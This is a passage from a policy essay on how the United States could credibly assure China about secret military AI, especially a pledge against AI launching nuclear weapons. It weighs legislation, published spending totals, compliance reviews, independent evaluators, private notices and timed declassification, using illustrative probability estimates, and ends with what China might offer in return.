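| No waivers for named classes of AI | The law, and whether lawmakers protest | Hide the program from Congress | The program's existence, to many more Americans | 86% |
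| Published totals | The number of AI programs and their cost | Relabel or regroup the work | Sudden growth in secret AI | 80% |
| Arms control compliance review | A yearly certificate | Mislead the reviewers | Almost nothing, if the certificate is short | 84% |
| Cleared outside evaluators | A one-word verdict | Show them an incomplete system | Possible weaknesses in the launch system | 90% |
| Private notices | A specific statement, sent to Chinese officials | Lie | Whatever the notice contains | 83% |
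| Declassification on a fixed date | The date now, the files later | Destroy records or never write them | Old methods that still work | 82% at first |

Each percentage assumes that the United States adopts only that reform. The percentages are based on invented numbers, so they can illustrate why one reform might help more than another, but they are not estimates of what Chinese officials think.

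### Laws that reach waived programs

Two senators have proposed bills covering the nuclear pledge. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. It would ban the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, killing with autonomous weapons without human authorization, and using AI to spy on Americans, according to her *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026). Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, followed in June with a bill that would ban using AI to "target or launch" nuclear weapons and developing offensive fully autonomous weapons, according to her *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026).

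These bans differ in ways that matter to a rival. Slotkin's would probably allow an AI system to choose the targets for a nuclear strike if a general ordered the launch, while Gillibrand's would probably prohibit it. Gillibrand's bill would also forbid building some autonomous weapons, whereas Slotkin's limits their use.

Slotkin expected the annual defense act to include her limits. She said the committee would put them in its basic text only if both parties agreed, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The Arms Control Association reported that the committee approved its bill on June 10, but that the bill's rules on AI and autonomous weapons drew largely on language from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed instead.

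A ban would apply to SAPs even if it didn't mention them, because a waiver excuses the Pentagon from standard reports to Congress, not from other laws. But adding the words "including waived programs" would leave government lawyers less room to argue that Congress had meant something else. It would also make clear to an engineer inside such a program that an order to break the ban was illegal. No prominent bill appears to contain such a clause.

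Exceptions could undo much of the benefit. Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary briefly waive the rule on autonomous weapons, according to the bill tracker Modern Action. If the secretary could do that secretly, Beijing would not know whether the rule was in force.

Suppose 80 percent of honest governments would accept a strict ban on AI nuclear launches, and 50 percent of cheating ones would too because they expected to break it undetected. If Washington accepted the ban, Beijing's odds that it was honest would rise from 4 to 1 to 6.4 to 1, or 86 percent. A law is also more durable than a policy, because repealing it takes a public vote. Anne Neuberger, a former White House and National Security Agency official, writes in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026) that American military doctrine doesn't require a "human in the loop", although military culture strongly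 favors one. A president could change that culture, but not a statute, by choosing different generals.

Congress could go further and forbid waivers for certain classes of AI, such as any system connected to nuclear launch orders, though nobody appears to have proposed this. Such a ban would raise the number of lawmakers entitled to hear about these programs from at most twelve to well over a hundred. If each lawmaker had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing a broken promise, the chance that at least one would do so would be 11 percent with twelve lawmakers and 70 percent with 120.

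That overstates the benefit, since a government willing to break the promise might also hide the program from Congress. If half of cheating governments hid it, the chance of exposure would fall to 35 percent, and hearing no protest would raise Beijing's belief that Washington is keeping its promise to 86 percent.

Telling more people also puts legitimate secrets at risk. If each lawmaker had a 0.1 percent chance of accidentally revealing one, the total risk would rise from about 1 percent to 11 percent. Congress could limit this risk by defining the classes narrowly and asking only about a program's existence and the rules for its use. "All AI" would be too broad, because it would put a large share of the Pentagon's secret work before the full committees.

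### Publishing totals

The government could publish the number of SAPs that involve AI and their combined cost. There is a precedent in intelligence spending. In 1998 the director of central intelligence declared under penalty of perjury that disclosing the size of the intelligence budget request would damage national security. In 2011 the government published that figure for the coming year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NRO Declassifies Secret Spy Satellite History* (2011). Officials can therefore overstate the danger of disclosing a single number.

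A rival would learn very little from a count of programs. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction, each program at every level of the SAP system counts as a separate SAP, including some that only organize other SAPs and protect no secrets of their own. Officials could double the count by reorganizing, or add a new weapon to an existing SAP without changing it.

Total spending would be harder to disguise, at least for large projects. If the Pentagon published a total of $500 million for secret AI and Beijing believed the figure, Beijing could be fairly sure that the money had not paid for a vast fleet of drones. Neither the cipher flaw nor software that could order a nuclear launch would visibly change the total, so publishing it would leave Beijing's belief in the nuclear pledge at 80 percent.

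Publishing total spending on AI special access programs, which nobody appears to have proposed, could make Beijing more nervous. If the total tripled in a year, Chinese officials would learn that something had changed but not what, and even an honest Pentagon would have trouble explaining the increase.

### Reviewing secret AI as the Pentagon reviews treaties

The Pentagon already has a procedure for checking whether its own work breaks arms control agreements. The Department of Defense's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Agreements* (2020) requires any office planning research, tests or operations that could reasonably raise a compliance question to get clearance first. Offices that are unsure whether they need clearance must ask.

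A compliance review group can examine the plan. The official who manages the relevant treaty chairs it, and its members come from the policy office, the general counsel and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The chair makes a recommendation, including any objections from other offices, and the under secretary for acquisition decides whether to certify the work. The Department of the Air Force's *International Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Treaties and Agreements* (2024) requires this certification for weapons programs that the department's arms control office has identified, both before they move to the next stage and after a significant change.

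SAPs have a separate route to compliance review. Under the 2020 directive, an office with a compliance problem in a SAP is to contact its SAP central office and the chairman of the Senior Review Group, who then brings in the compliance reviewers. But the Department of Defense's 2024 directive on SAPs says the group has no designated chair. Though someone may have taken over the job informally, on paper the route to the arms control reviewers now depends on a position that doesn't exist. The Pentagon could fix this with a one-sentence amendment.

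The Department of Homeland Security created similar reviews for its biodefense research. Outsiders have been able to discuss how such reviews work without seeing the secret research. In February 2008, two arms control research centers, a scientific association and the Pentagon's National Defense University sponsored a meeting on the subject, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ensuring Compliance With the Biological Weapons Convention* (2009).

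The biodefense reviews are a useful model for AI because both fields involve research that can serve attack or defense. Those reviews applied a treaty, but no arms control agreement limits military AI, so Congress or the president would have to order officials to review AI programs against a particular promise, such as the nuclear pledge. Nobody appears to have proposed this for AI SAPs.

Beijing sees none of the Pentagon's current reviews. To reassure it, the Pentagon could publish a yearly certificate, signed by a named official, stating that no program, including waived programs, lets AI order a nuclear launch. The certificate would reveal almost nothing else. The under secretary for acquisition, who signs the existing certificates, is also responsible for buying weapons, so a second signature from the State Department would make the statement more credible, because its diplomats would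 have to answer for a lie.

The larger risk is that the reviewers would be wrong. Officials may prefer not to know about a risky project, as in Joseph and Poznansky's model, and the people running it may describe it misleadingly. If 95 percent of honest governments and 70 percent of cheating ones would produce a clean certificate, Beijing's belief that the government is honest would rise to 84 percent.

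The review would help American officials more than one would expect from that number. A diplomat could check whether a promise was true before making it, which would reduce the risk of an honest but false denial. The 2020 directive also makes the under secretary for policy responsible for compliance questions from other countries, so it would be clear who should handle Chinese questions about an AI promise.

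### A verdict from outside evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a proposal that comes close to independent evaluation. Trump's June 2026 order on AI has the director of the National Security Agency help write secret tests of models' cyber abilities and make the final decision on which models cross the threshold. Under the proposal, separate research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would run the tests. These centers work mainly for the government and already have cleared staff and secure computers.

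For each standard, the center would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The National Security Agency would still make the final decision. The proposal suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

The proposal is meant to make the government's judgments about commercial models more reliable. The center's report would be classified, so Beijing would learn nothing from it. To apply the idea to the nuclear pledge, evaluators would have to answer a different question and publish the verdict. They might trace every route a launch order could take to a missile and check that each one requires a person to act. They would then publish only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", much like the light on an information barrier.

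Independence from the Pentagon would also matter more. The proposal relies on these centers partly because AI companies don't fund them. But the Pentagon sponsors them, and Beijing would worry about the Pentagon's influence, not the companies'. To address this, each party's senior members on the armed services committees could choose half of the evaluators. An opposition party that wanted to embarrass the president would have little reason to choose people who would cover up a violation.

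If honest governments would get a "yes" 90 percent of the time and cheating ones 40 percent of the time, this reform alone would raise Beijing's belief to 90 percent. A government could cheat mainly by leaving a system out of what it showed evaluators. Evaluators could reduce that risk by choosing which bases, computers and exercises to examine.

Evaluation also carries the greatest security risk of the seven reforms. To answer the question properly, the evaluators would need a map of how the United States orders a nuclear launch, which would be valuable to a foreign spy. Even the verdict could do harm, because Beijing might infer from an "undetermined" verdict that part of the system was confused or badly documented, and an enemy might try to exploit that. As with an information barrier, the government would also have to set the question in advance.

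### Telling the rival privately

Washington could privately tell Beijing, for instance, that a new AI system would help interpret missile warnings but that officers would still confirm every warning by other means. A private notice would not alarm the public or reveal the system to other countries, and the two governments would not have to agree on anything first.

American rules allow such a notice but were not written with rivals in mind. The secretary or deputy secretary of defense must normally approve any disclosure of SAP information to a foreign government. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction encourages sharing with countries whose forces complement American forces, which means allies. Notifying China about a SAP would be extraordinary, and no one appears to have proposed it. Officials could use the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September, though it was created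 for accidents.

A private promise is easy to fake because no journalist or opposition politician can contradict it. A specific promise is better than a general one because it gives Chinese intelligence something to check. If "Officers confirm every warning" proves false, Beijing will also doubt the next notice. But suppose 90 percent of honest governments and 75 percent of cheating ones would be willing to send that notice. Beijing's belief that the government is honest would then rise only to 83 percent.

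The risk of sharing information with Beijing depends on what the United States shares. The risk could be low for the nuclear pledge, since the United States benefits when rivals know that people control its weapons. But an exact description of how officers confirm a warning might show an attacker how to mislead them. Allies could also object if they learned that Washington was telling Beijing things it had not told them.

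### Opening the files on a fixed date

Colaresi's findings support disclosing secrets later, once they are less dangerous. The United States already does this to some extent. President Obama's order on classification automatically declassifies most historically important records after 25 years, but agencies can exempt several kinds, including some on weapons technology and codebreaking. The Department of Defense's SAP directive makes an under secretary responsible for maintaining exemptions for whole categories of SAP records. Archived SAPs also keep their protections.

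A stronger rule for AI might declassify the limits on each program's use, and any cancellation, after ten years unless the president signed an extension. An official considering breaking the nuclear pledge would then know that the evidence would probably come out, possibly while they were still in public life. Nobody appears to have proposed such a rule for AI SAPs.

The threat of exposure deters officials near retirement less, and people who expect to be exposed may keep no records or destroy them, as Sidney Gottlieb did at the CIA. The rule would therefore do little to reassure Beijing before any files are opened. If 70 percent of honest governments and 60 percent of cheating ones would accept the rule, acceptance would raise Beijing's belief that it is dealing with an honest government from about 80 percent to 82 percent.

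The effect could grow with time. Suppose the first files opened in 2037 and showed no breach of the Pentagon's pledge. If a cheating government had only a 40 percent chance of leaving files that clean, Beijing would become about 91 percent confident that the pledge had been kept. Chinese officials would still have to judge whether the president in 2037 was as honest as the one in 2027, but they would have a record of kept promises to consult, which neither country now has in this field.

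Ten years may be too short a time to keep some secrets. A codebreaking method could still work against old messages, and nuclear launch procedures can stay in use for decades. The rule should therefore cover the limits on what AI may do, but not technical details of the launch system.

### Why the reforms don't simply add up

If each reform except the published totals worked independently, together they would raise Beijing's belief in the nuclear pledge to about 98 percent. But most of them would fail for the same reason. A small group that hid a program from Congress would probably hide it from the compliance reviewers and outside evaluators too, and it would keep few records.

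Suppose 30 percent of cheating governments could hide their program from every American overseer. The overseers would then report nothing wrong in at least 30 percent of cases of cheating, and adding more overseers would not change that. Even if they caught all the other cheats and never raised a false alarm, a clean report could raise Beijing's odds that Washington was complying only from 4 to 1 (80 percent) to 13.3 to 1 (93 percent). Beijing could reach the 95 percent it wants only if no more than 21 percent of cheating governments could hide their program.

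Scoring the reforms separately therefore understates the value of those that reduce this shared weakness. The Federation of American Scientists describes some SAPs as SAPs within SAPs, so a person with access to one level may not know about the next. An evaluator with the right to choose where to look could find a hidden level that a committee would never think to ask about. An engineer who knew that the law applied to waived programs might report what the evaluator missed. Baum and Potter argue in *War and Democratic Constraint* that voters can hold leaders to account only when a strong opposition can expose their mistakes and the news media can spread the story. The opposition and the media can do this for a secret program only if someone inside it is willing to talk.

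The reforms would do less to reassure Beijing about the swarm. Beijing would start with more doubt, because the swarm would give the Pentagon a real advantage. An honest Pentagon would also be less willing to accept a ban, so failing to pass one would not prove bad faith. A law against using the cipher flaw would offer almost no reassurance, and even an honest evaluator could vouch only for the discoveries they had been shown.

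### What could China offer in return?

China could copy the form of most of these reforms without giving rivals the same reasons to believe them. The National People's Congress could pass the same ban on AI nuclear launches, but the Communist Party controls the legislature, the courts and the press, and the armed forces answer to the party. Levy and Mabe note that authoritarian states lack the open political competition that makes a democracy's signals credible.

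China has its own overseers, party inspectors who investigate senior officers. In 2024 the party expelled two former defense ministers for corruption, one of whom had commanded the country's nuclear missile force, so the inspectors can reach the top of the military when Xi wants them to. But because they report to the same leadership that would decide to break a promise, they could reassure Washington that a general won't break it against Xi's orders, but not that Xi will keep it.

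A published order from the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi commands the armed forces, would be somewhat more credible than a statement by diplomats, because thousands of officers would have to learn it. If American intelligence later obtained training manuals, it could compare them with the order. A match would give Washington a reason to believe the order that did not depend on China's word, while a contradiction would expose a specific lie by Beijing.

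Private notices would work about as well from Beijing as from Washington, because neither country's legislature is involved. China could also accept evaluators from outside its own system, perhaps experts both governments chose from neutral countries. They would see far more sensitive material than Chinese officials would like, and the government's fear of exposing weakness to its own people would make this especially hard to accept. In return for this access, Washington might have to accept the same foreign evaluators, which would reveal more of its secrets to outsiders than using cleared Americans would.

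China's most persuasive offer may be to keep most of its nuclear warheads in storage, away from the missiles, as it did for decades. No software can launch a warhead that soldiers have not yet attached to a missile. The United States could monitor storage sites and convoys by satellite, though it might miss a few warheads. But the Pentagon believes that China has been preparing part of its force to launch faster. Keeping warheads in storage would also slow China's response to a surprise attack, which many Chinese strategists already fear. Accepting that risk would make the offer believable, but Beijing might refuse because of it.

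The two countries could offer different measures. The United States could offer a law and a published verdict, which are credible because other Americans can challenge the president. China could offer a written order, private notices and some visible limit on its missiles. Members of Congress might ask why the United States should bind itself by law when China's law would mean so little. That question has a good answer for the nuclear pledge, since the United States would give up nothing it wants by forbidding a machine to launch its missiles, but it would be much harder to answer for the swarm.
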